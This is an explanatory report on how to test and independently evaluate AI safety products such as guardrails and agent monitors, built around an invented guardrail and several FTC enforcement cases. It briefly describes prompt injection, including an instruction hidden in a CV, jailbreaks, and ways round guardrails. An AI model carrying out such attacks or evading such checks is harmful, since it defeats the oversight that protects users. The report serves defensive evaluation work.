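# Independent assurance of AI safety products: security testing, pre-registered evaluation, published findings, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties

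## AI safety products, the claims made for them and the ways to check

An AI safety product is software that a company (the vendor) sells to make AI systems safer, more secure or easier to govern. Some block dangerous messages before they reach a chatbot. Others monitor what an AI system does, detect machine-written text, attack a model to find its weak points, or keep records for regulators. The vendor usually supplies the evidence that the product works. Assurance means gathering evidence that someone other than the vendor can rely on. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the British government's technology department (DSIT), describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, and reserves "justified trust" for trust that rests on reliable evidence.

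The market is young and crowded. The October 2026 update of Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a vendor-compiled directory, lists 457 companies in 14 categories. Two years earlier, Palit and Woods searched for a narrower class of product, tools that filter a language model's inputs and outputs, and found 13 (*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, 2025).

### What the products take in and put out

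A guardrail is a filter of that kind. A large language model (LLM), the sort of AI behind chatbots, produces text in reply to a prompt. The guardrail sits in front of the model, behind it, or both, and checks the user's message, any documents the application has fetched and the model's draft reply. It returns a verdict, usually allow or block, often with a category and a score. Some guardrails return more than a verdict. In the guardrail service of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, content filters only allow or block, but a feature called "automated reasoning checks" compares a reply with the customer's policy rules and identifies the rule the reply contradicts or the assumption it leaves unstated.

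Agent monitors do a similar job for AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as sending emails, running code and moving files. The monitor reads the trace, a running log of the agent's steps, and raises alerts or halts an action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates "neural" guardrails, in which a second language model screens the trace, from "symbolic" ones, which enforce explicit rules. The difference affects testing because an evaluator can learn a good deal about a rule by reading it, but can learn about a second model mostly by trying it out.

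A detector's only input is a finished piece of content, such as an essay or a video, and its output is a label or a probability that the content is machine-made or harmful.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. A red-teaming tool is given access to a model or an application, attacks it, and produces a list of the attacks with a report of which ones succeeded. Palit and Woods excluded Garak, a scanner that tries known attacks on language models, from their comparison because it creates prompts rather than filtering them. Red-teaming products are hard to judge because a short list of findings may mean either that the target is strong or that the tool is weak.

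Governance and compliance platforms are the furthest removed from the model. They use inventories of a company's AI systems, along with its policies, test results and staff answers to questionnaires, to produce risk scores, audit trails and reports. The danger is that a bad measurement may be mistaken for a good one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

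### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection exploits applications that combine a developer's instructions with text from a less trusted source in a single prompt to a language model. An attacker who controls some of the less trusted text can add their own instructions to it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the application will read later, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need to use the application themselves. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV in white text that screening software will read but a person will miss.

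NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user meant to get round restrictions on what the model will produce, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Palit and Woods distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attacker's goal. A jailbreaker wants to defeat the model's safety rules, while an injector wants something from the application, such as private data or a corrupted answer. The categories overlap in practice, and NIST describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override a developer's instructions.

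David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep data and commands apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. David C therefore tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If that is right, a guardrail can only make attacks succeed less often, and buyers need to know by how much.

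### Why buyers cannot easily judge

The running example is Wardgate, an invented guardrail that its vendor plans to launch in a few months. It sits between a bank's customers and the bank's chatbot, inspects every message, fetched document and reply, and returns "allow" or "block". The vendor advertises it as "99% accurate", a figure its own staff measured on messages they had collected. This could mean that Wardgate catches 99% of attacks, that it sorts 99% of all messages correctly, or something else.

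AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses from language models. That figure is a maximum, so typical accuracy could be lower, and the announcement does not name a test set.

Suppose the bank tries Wardgate for a month before buying. A guardrail can go wrong in two ways, and *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures both. The bypass rate is the share of attacks that reach the AI system without the guardrail stepping in at any point, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless instructions that it stops by mistake. The bank will soon find out about false positives, because blocked customers complain. Bypasses are harder to notice, because in the log they look like any other message that Wardgate allowed. Attacks may also be rare. If the chatbot receives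 one real attack a day, the trial will contain about 30 of them. Wardgate would miss 3 if it caught 90% of attacks and 15 if it caught half, and the bank would not have a list of the misses in either case.

Attackers also change their methods, so a figure measured on last year's attacks may be a poor guide to performance against next year's. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request without limit. Open-source code can make the problem worse. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way for an agent's developer to prove that a particular guardrail ran. The method requires the guardrail's code to be open source, and a dishonest developer can use that code to work out a jailbreak. The paper also acknowledges that most casual users will not assess a guardrail's quality from its code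 and will trust the community's judgement.

Vendors also choose how to test their products, and that choice can greatly affect the accuracy they report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, describes one such case in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). Workado sold a detector of AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC's complaint alleged that the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users were submitting marketing copy. According to the FTC, independent testing put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Such a gap can arise without anyone faking a number, because a detector trained on academic writing may well perform very well on academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado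 from making claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, but it came after customers had relied on the accuracy claim.

Buyers will find few neutral comparisons of AI safety products. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory from a software-security community, states that a listing is not an endorsement, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has a similar disclaimer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports that 85% of the agent security and safety benchmarks it examined state no verifiable requirement, so a good score on these benchmarks does not establish that an agent obeys any particular rule. Developers also gave no safety evaluation information for most of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), and nine of the 30 had no documented guardrails.

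### Checks by the vendor, the customer and a third party

A vendor's own staff are in the best position to check its product, since they have the code, the training data and the record of what went wrong during development. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at the time, but unlikely to be enough, because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving. Compulsory publication may not fix this, since NTIA notes that firms which expect outside scrutiny of their self-assessments may examine themselves less rigorously.

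As the buyer, the bank knows what its own customers write and can insist on seeing evidence before it signs a contract. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* gives buyers a template for suppliers to report the results of red teaming and performance tests, along with contract clauses that oblige suppliers to be more open. These give buyers more of the supplier's evidence, but they produce no new measurements unless the buyer also runs tests, and few buyers employ people who can attack a guardrail competently.

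Third-party checks are done by people outside the team that built the product. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write that these outsiders have less of a conflict of interest but may lack access to critical data. Palit and Woods, for example, could evaluate only seven of the 13 tools they identified because owners of proprietary products did not take part. The weight a third party's verdict deserves depends on how independent the third party is and how deeply it examined the product, which some schemes grade as assurance levels.

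It also depends on what the outsiders do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, sorts third-party work by function. Assessors may confirm the developer's tests by re-running them or reviewing the reasoning. They may test the same claims with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness assessment. Or they may provide expertise and extra staff, which the Forum says is less about evaluating safety claims. In Wardgate's case, re-running the test on the vendor's own messages would show whether the staff had calculated 99% correctly. To find out whether the figure holds for other messages, the evaluator would have to choose the messages.

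### Six methods and the question each answers

NIST's glossary defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities to determine whether its controls are adequate and whether practice follows policy. An auditor at Wardgate's vendor would ask who can change the blocking rules, who can read stored customer messages, and whether anyone reviews either kind of access. Usage varies, however. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for broader work that also covers how people built the system. A buyer who reads "independently audited" should find out which sense the vendor means.

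In a penetration test, specialists attack the product with the vendor's permission, within an agreed scope and time. The NCSC's definition, quoted in LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*, describes testers trying to breach a system with an adversary's tools and techniques. NIST's *penetration testing* entry adds that the target may be single components or the whole application. This matters for Wardgate, which is ordinary software as well as a message classifier. Testers who could not get messages past the classifier might still find an administrator's page that lets them switch it off. The test checks whether a skilled attacker with the same time and access could get in, and a single successful breach shows that one could.

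An evaluation measures how often a product does what its vendor claims, and on what kinds of input. It therefore needs many cases, whereas a penetration test needs only one. The evaluator collects attacks and harmless messages, decides the right answer for each, runs them all through the product and counts how many it handles correctly. Because evaluators could bias the result by changing the test after seeing the numbers, some file a time-stamped plan beforehand, which researchers call pre-registration.

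Certification compares a product, person, process or firm's management with a written standard. The UK government's roadmap considers schemes for certifying assurance professionals, processes and firms, but leaves the certification of AI products outside its scope. Conformity assessment is similar to certification, and DSIT defines it as demonstrating that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. A product certificate shows that a particular version met the standard on a particular date. According to the roadmap, certification is static, and certifying assurance processes while best practice is still emerging may suggest a consensus where none exists. Certification can also be slow. In a 2021 survey cited in the roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and Wardgate's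 code could change many times in that period.

Coordinated disclosure is a procedure for handling a flaw after someone has found it, and does not itself test anything. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and tells the public later, on an agreed timetable. If a researcher immediately publishes a way past Wardgate, every attacker can use it against every customer, but if the researcher tells nobody, the bank goes on relying on a broken filter.

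A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet stated rules. Unlike a penetration tester, who is paid whatever the outcome, a bounty hunter earns money only by finding something. A bounty is used to learn what a large and varied crowd can find that hired specialists missed. An absence of reports is hard to interpret, because the product may be sound or the reward may have been too small to attract skilled people.

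### What is different before launch

The main reason to check early, according to Kim and colleagues, is that problems are typically easier and less costly to fix then. If an evaluator finds a hole in Wardgate before launch, the vendor can fix it before any bank customer is exposed. The vendor can also withdraw or reword the 99% claim before anyone buys the product.

An evaluator who tests a product before launch can't see how customers use it. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) gives an example. Before launching Aila, an AI lesson-planning tool, its developers checked its moderation component against existing lessons that human experts had already assessed for sensitive content. After launch, they could draw on 45,000 lessons that users had created, and their review found awkward cases, including lessons on events more recent than the underlying model's training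 data and on topics that schools teach outside the national curriculum. The existing curriculum lessons were unlikely to include many of these. An evaluator who tests Wardgate before launch also has to guess what bank customers will write, and will probably guess wrong in places.

The vendor may also change the model inside Wardgate, or the score at which it blocks a message, between the test and the launch. The result would then not apply to the product on sale. The evaluator therefore has to record which version and settings were tested, and the vendor has to freeze them or accept a retest.

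An evaluator needs the vendor's consent to test an unreleased product, because it exists only on the vendor's machines. Once Wardgate is on sale, a researcher may be able to buy access. According to the UK government's roadmap, firms hold back information because of commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver, ignorance of the risks and fear that oversharing will weaken security. The Frontier Model Forum observes that even replicating a developer's tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that this is often difficult.

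## Turning a vendor's claim into a testable statement

The claim "Wardgate is 99% accurate" is too vague to be proved false. If an evaluator measures 80%, the vendor can reply that it meant a different kind of accuracy, different messages or a newer version. The vendor and evaluator therefore need to agree before the test on a statement that a result could show to be false. NTIA lists many things that an audit of an AI system should cover, from training data to internal oversight. An audit meant only to substantiate a claim can be limited to the first item, which is whether the system suits the setting where people will use it and whether its processes, controls and performance are "as claimed".

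### From slogan to claim

The vendor first has to name the property it is claiming. "Accurate" could refer to blocking prompt injection, blocking jailbreaks or keeping customer data out of replies, and a product may do one of these well and another badly. If the vendor chooses prompt injection, both direct and indirect, the evaluator still needs a rule for what counts as a block. Wardgate might let a poisoned document through but stop the resulting reply. No harm has reached the customer in that case, so it seems fair to count it as a success, as long as the claim is worded to include such cases.

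The statement should also specify the version and the settings. If Wardgate blocks at a lower cut-off score, it catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. A vendor could measure the detection rate at a strict setting and the false-positive rate at a lenient one, then advertise two true figures that no customer could get with any single setting.

The FTC's complaint against Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools and stadiums, shows how much a sensitivity setting can affect error rates. According to the summary in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and at higher settings the false-positive rate rose to as much as 50%. The FTC says that at one school the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, someone stabbed a student with it,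 and officials then raised the sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate. Wardgate's vendor should therefore state the version, the cut-off and any optional features, and give both error rates for that configuration.

The claim also needs to specify the attacker. Someone who pastes in old attacks from a public list is much easier to stop than someone who has read Wardgate's documentation and can see each verdict. The attacker's budget, meaning the number of tries, the hours or the money, matters just as much. Stopping 99% of attempts is far weaker than stopping 99% of attackers. If Wardgate stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 tries has a 1 − 0.99^100 chance of getting at least one through, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each block will do better than that, and one who keeps sending near copies of the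 same message will do worse.

The claim must also name the kind of traffic, which Workado's claim about its AI-text detector failed to do. For Wardgate, that means the language, subject and source of the text, including fetched documents. The harmless messages should include some that look a lot like attacks, such as one from a customer who asks how scammers get round security questions and is probably worried about fraud.

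The claim still needs a metric and a threshold. The detection rate and the false-positive rate should replace "accuracy", for reasons shown in the arithmetic below. The threshold is the number at which the claim fails. "At least 99%" sets one, whereas almost any result is consistent with "up to 99%". A single counterexample disproves a claim of "all", "never" or "zero", so such claims are easy to test, but vendors would be unwise to make them. The evaluator also has to allow for chance, because a measured 98.5% on a small set of attacks does not show that the true rate is below 99%.

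Put together, the vendor's slogan might become:

> Wardgate 2.4, at its default cut-off and with document scanning on, stops at least 99% of prompt-injection attacks on an English-language retail bank's chatbot and blocks at most 1% of harmless customer messages. The attacker has the documentation and sees every verdict, but does not have the code. The attacker may try up to 50 versions of each attack, and Wardgate fails to stop that attack if any version succeeds.

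The vendor may find that it can't promise 99% on those terms. It would then have to advertise a lower figure or claim protection only against a weaker attacker, and the bank would learn more from either claim than it did from the slogan.

### What 99% means when attacks are rare

Suppose, in the simpler case of single prompts, that Wardgate really does have a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. Wardgate catches 990 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which comes to 9,990 false alarms. Only 990 of the bank's 10,980 alarms, about 9%, are real.

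Wardgate has also sorted 990,000 of the million prompts correctly, so "99% accurate" is true. But a product that blocks nothing would score higher on the vendor's own metric. It would get all 999,000 harmless prompts right and only the 1,000 attacks wrong, making it 99.9% accurate.

The cause is the base rate, the share of prompts that are attacks. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

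share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With d at 99% and f at 1%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Attacks per million prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

An evaluator may well build a test set that is half attacks, because it measures both error rates efficiently. On such a set, 99% of Wardgate's alarms would be real, but advertising that figure would badly mislead a bank whose traffic looks like the third row. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't depend on the share of attacks, so the vendor should publish those two and let each buyer apply its own base rate, though the bank may have to guess at its own.

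The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would catch nine more attacks per million prompts. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 8,991 false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real. If the bank's staff spend two minutes on each alarm, reviewing the original 10,980 would take 366 hours. If nobody reviews them, Wardgate blocks 9,990 legitimate messages. The bank should know that number, but it might accept blocking that many if one successful attack could empty an account.

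Evolv's scanners produced much the same ratio in a trial on the New York subway. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports 2,749 scans with 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, so 9% of the 130 alarms were for a knife. The false positives were about 4% of all scans, which sounds much better. Neither percentage measures how many weapons the scanners missed.

### Claims for governance products

Claims for governance platforms are harder to test, because nobody can count "oversight" or "accountability". Existing governance tools also have a poor record of measurement. VentureBeat reports that *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum review, covered 18 tools used by governments and multilateral organisations. The review found that 38% of them, a figure cited in the UK government's roadmap, included "faulty fixes", meaning unsuitable or ineffective ways to measure AI systems,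 particularly for fairness and explainability. Some came from companies that also build the AI systems being measured. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some tools did not suit the organisation's use of AI, others had not been thoroughly vetted, and many came without an explanation of what they were and how they worked.

The 38% is about seven tools, and the sample was not drawn from commercial compliance platforms, so the figure doesn't show how often those platforms fail. The review is also three years old. Kaye has since written a paper on governance tools used in Canada, Chile and Singapore, which she discusses in *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*, an episode of the Privacy on the Ground podcast. In comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum asked for a verifiable, repeatable environment for testing such tools.

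An evaluator can still test a governance platform by working out which errors would make a claim false, and then trying to cause them. Suppose the bank also buys a platform whose vendor makes four claims.

**"It logs everything your AI does."** The evaluator sends 10,000 numbered requests through the chatbot and keeps a separate list of them. During the test, they overload the system, restart the logging service and cut its network connection, because a log is most likely to lose entries then. If any request on the list is missing from the log, the claim is false. If the vendor also calls the records tamper-proof, the evaluator logs in as an administrator and tries to change one. The platform may also log only the systems connected to it, so the evaluator sets up an AI tool without registering it and checks whether the platform detects it.

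**"It enforces your policies."** A platform may record that the bank forbids unapproved models, or it may prevent staff from using them. The evaluator tries to deploy an unapproved model by every available route: the dashboard, the programming interface, an administrator's account and an emergency override. They then switch the platform off and try again. If the model goes live by any route that the claim covers, the platform has recorded the policy but not enforced it.

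**"It maps your systems to the law."** To be testable, this claim needs to name a law and a date, since laws change. The evaluator writes descriptions of, say, 50 imaginary AI systems, and two lawyers separately list the duties that apply to each before they see the platform's answers. The evaluator then counts the duties that the platform missed or wrongly added, leaving out cases where the lawyers disagree because those can't fairly count against the platform. If the lawyers disagree often, the vendor should not advertise a "correct" mapping. The evaluator can also change one fact in a description, such as whether the system makes decisions about job applicants, and check that the platform changes its answer when it should.

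**"It measures fairness."** A tester can check this claim by planting an unfairness of known size and seeing whether the metric detects it. Suppose the platform judges Wardgate by comparing the share of messages it blocks from two groups of customers, fluent English writers and people writing in a second language, who send 10,000 messages each. The fluent group's messages include 200 attacks, and Wardgate blocks all of those plus 100 harmless messages. The second group sends no attacks, and Wardgate blocks 300 of its harmless messages. Wardgate has blocked 3% of each group's messages, so the platform reports equal treatment. Yet Wardgate has wrongly blocked 3% of the second group's harmless messages and only about 1% of the first group's. The platform's arithmetic is correct, but it should have compared the shares of harmless messages blocked. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary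 of *Risky Analysis*, mentions a related fault, the "off-label" use of measurement methods, a term borrowed from medicine for use outside the intended purpose.

Vendors may also promise that a platform "reduces AI risk", which is the hardest claim to test. Kim and colleagues say it would take long studies across several fields to show that a better development process causes better results, and they do not try to show this. To support the promise, a vendor would need to compare similar teams with and without the platform. Even then, recorded incidents might increase because a team with better records notices more of them.

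### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, a vendor that advertises first and tests afterwards may have broken the law even if the test goes well. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement, a firm must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. This includes claims that a reasonable reader would take an advertisement to imply. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A firm that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it advertises. Evidence gathered later may persuade the agency to drop a case or narrow an order, but it does not remove the firm's liability.

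The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about health benefits and safety features, requiring scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession accepts. It is unclear whether that standard would cover a guardrail that protects a bank's data. Wardgate's 99% figure is a problem even under the ordinary rule, because it comes from messages the vendor's own staff collected, and a bank would naturally read it as a prediction about the bank's customers.

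Workado's case is the closest to Wardgate's. The company told customers that it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's proposed order covers detectors of AI-made images and video as well as text. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (FTC, 2025) describes the evidence Workado needs as sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". Timeliness would matter a great deal for a guardrail tested on last year's attacks. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

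Even the FTC's own figure in that case is ambiguous. In the analysis, the detector scored around 53% on non-academic "AI-generated text", which would make the figure a detection rate. The agency's press release, as the National Law Review quotes it, gives 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", which could include human writing. If 53% is a detection rate, the comparison with a coin toss holds only if the detector also flagged about half of human writing, which the figure alone doesn't show.

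In the Evolv case, the public version of a test report also looked better than the full one. The company promoted a study by a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi as "third party validation". NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version and withheld a 52-page one, in which the scanners caught most guns but only 58% of knives. According to IPVM, a firm that first published the longer report, the public version left out all the results for very small pistols. The evaluator noted a "100% detection rate prior to adding additional rigors" but did not explain the rigours. A buyer can't interpret either rate without knowing how hard the test was. According to Ferguson's summary, the FTC also alleged that Evolv failed to disclose that it had helped to design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report.

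A federal court entered the agreed order in December 2024. Its text, included in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), treats detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items and doing both together as three separate claims. Evolv may make such claims only if it already holds evidence that is sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so it can't rely on one good test and ignore the bad ones. The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had piloted the system for at least 30 days before buying. It does not explain this exception. Perhaps the reason was that those schools had seen the product for themselves, although a month's pilot would reveal false alarms much more easily than missed knives. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces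 resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) the company stressed that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers in presentations that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The company submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST published the results. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the error rates in those results differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms were also outside the top 100 on the false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to recognise two images of the same person. IntelliVision claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC found that it had used images of about 100,000 people and made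 variants of them. According to the FTC, the final order bars claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing unless the company has competent and reliable testing. IntelliVision made the bias claims until early 2024, so publishing contrary test results was not enough by itself to stop them.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC has since pulled back from restricting AI tools for how people might misuse them, but still acts against deception about what they can do. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an "AI-powered" advertising service (FTC, 2026). The firms had claimed that the service targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's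 devices, but the FTC alleged that it used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. A buyer could have refuted the firms' claim by asking what data the service used, without measuring any error rate.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 is more relevant to Wardgate. As DiResta explains, a wrong output from an AI system does not necessarily raise a legal issue, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. A vendor that publishes an honest error rate should therefore face less legal risk than one that promises no errors. In October 2026 the FTC also confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

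## Independence: who pays, who gets access and who may publish

Hiring an outsider does little by itself to make a test independent, as the dispute over Evolv's university report showed. A vendor usually pays for the test, decides what the evaluator may see of an unreleased product, and writes a contract that may let it withhold the results. The vendor can benefit from these powers without threatening anyone, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired again can guess which findings would be unwelcome.

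### Money

The crudest arrangement is a fee that depends on the result. Wardgate's vendor might offer £40,000 for a test and another £10,000 if the detection rate exceeds 99%. Few reputable evaluators would sign that, but subtler terms can have a similar effect, such as a final instalment that is due only when the vendor "accepts" the report, or a promise of work on the next version. The contract should fix the fee and payment dates before testing starts, and make the last payment due when the evaluator delivers the report, whatever it contains.

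Some evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI models, refuse fees. METR, a nonprofit, takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, took no payment for a six-week assessment inside OpenAI that it agreed to in November 2026. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

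Evaluators who work unpaid need another source of income. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. The policy also commits Transluce to disclosing any paid evaluation. An unrestricted donation is a poor way to buy a particular finding, but an organisation that gets 38% of its income from the staff of two companies has reason to care what those people think of it. The policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% excludes any donations from former Anthropic employees who kept their shares.

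A small firm that tests guardrails probably can't live on donations, but when a vendor pays it, it can publish the fee and the share of its annual income that came from that vendor. An evaluator can afford to lose Wardgate's vendor as a customer if the vendor provides 5% of its income, but not if it provides 60%.

### Access

A vendor can also get a favorable report by making the test too weak to find much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Short or shallow access can cause false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. It can also cause false positives, because the evaluator has no time to repeat a surprising result. The evaluator Apollo Research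 and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Wardgate's evaluator should have the following in the contract:

- the exact build that will go on sale, with its default settings
- the documentation, the cut-off score and the vendor's own test results, including bad ones
- enough queries per hour to run the whole test more than once
- a named engineer who answers questions within a day or two
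- a minimum number of working days, counted from when the system first works properly.

A fixed build prevents the vendor from quietly supplying a stricter version for the test. The evaluator can publish a hash of the software with the report. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A bank that installs Wardgate on its own machines can then compute the hash of its copy and check it against the published one. This doesn't work if Wardgate runs only on the vendor's servers, because customers never have the file. The evaluator could then keep some test messages private and send them again after launch to compare the results.

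Evaluators often discover during an evaluation that they need more access than they requested. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce can request more access and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Wardgate's evaluator could adopt the same term at no cost. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to exclude a tester with a record of harsh findings, so an evaluator should at least report how many people the company rejected.

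### Publication

Editorial control means that the evaluator decides what the report concludes. The vendor may correct factual errors and request the removal of certain kinds of information, such as customers' data and details of an unrepaired flaw. The contract should list those kinds and set a deadline after which the evaluator may publish without the vendor's reply. It should also require the vendor to link to the full report whenever it quotes any part, which would have made Evolv's shortened version much less useful to the company.

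Even a narrow right of redaction can remove a lot of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to trust its judgement of that evidence.

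Apollo Research negotiated similar terms for a four-month project at OpenAI by a team of six. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work "meta-transparency". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

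None of this helps if the vendor can keep the whole project secret. METR let any of the companies in its early 2026 assessment (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Silent withdrawals can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose Wardgate's vendor commissions four separate tests, each with a standard error of three percentage points, and publishes only the best result. On average, that result will overstate Wardgate's true detection rate by about three points through luck alone. The remedy is to announce the test when it begins and let the evaluator publish whatever happens, including a withdrawal by the vendor.

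Customers who run their own tests may be unable to publish the results, because some software licences forbid publishing benchmarks without the vendor's consent. Programmers call these terms "DeWitt clauses" after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin database researcher. His group's 1983 benchmark showed Oracle's database performing badly, and Oracle then introduced such a term. If Wardgate's licence had a similar clause, the bank could measure an 80% detection rate and be unable to warn other banks without Wardgate's consent. Most published results would then come from tests that the vendor liked.

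Courts have sometimes rejected these terms. In *People v. Network Associates* (2003), a New York court stopped a maker of antivirus software from telling customers that they needed its permission to publish reviews or benchmark results. The court found the company's wording deceptive, so other no-benchmark clauses may be enforceable, and a researcher who ignores one could still be sued. The bank is better off striking the clause before it signs. If the vendor fears incompetent tests, it can ask anyone who publishes a result to include enough detail for others to repeat the test.

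### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Negotiating these terms separately for each test is slow, and the weaker party may concede too much. A standard set of terms helps with both problems. Transluce's *Governance* lists one, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, published on 4 December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results.

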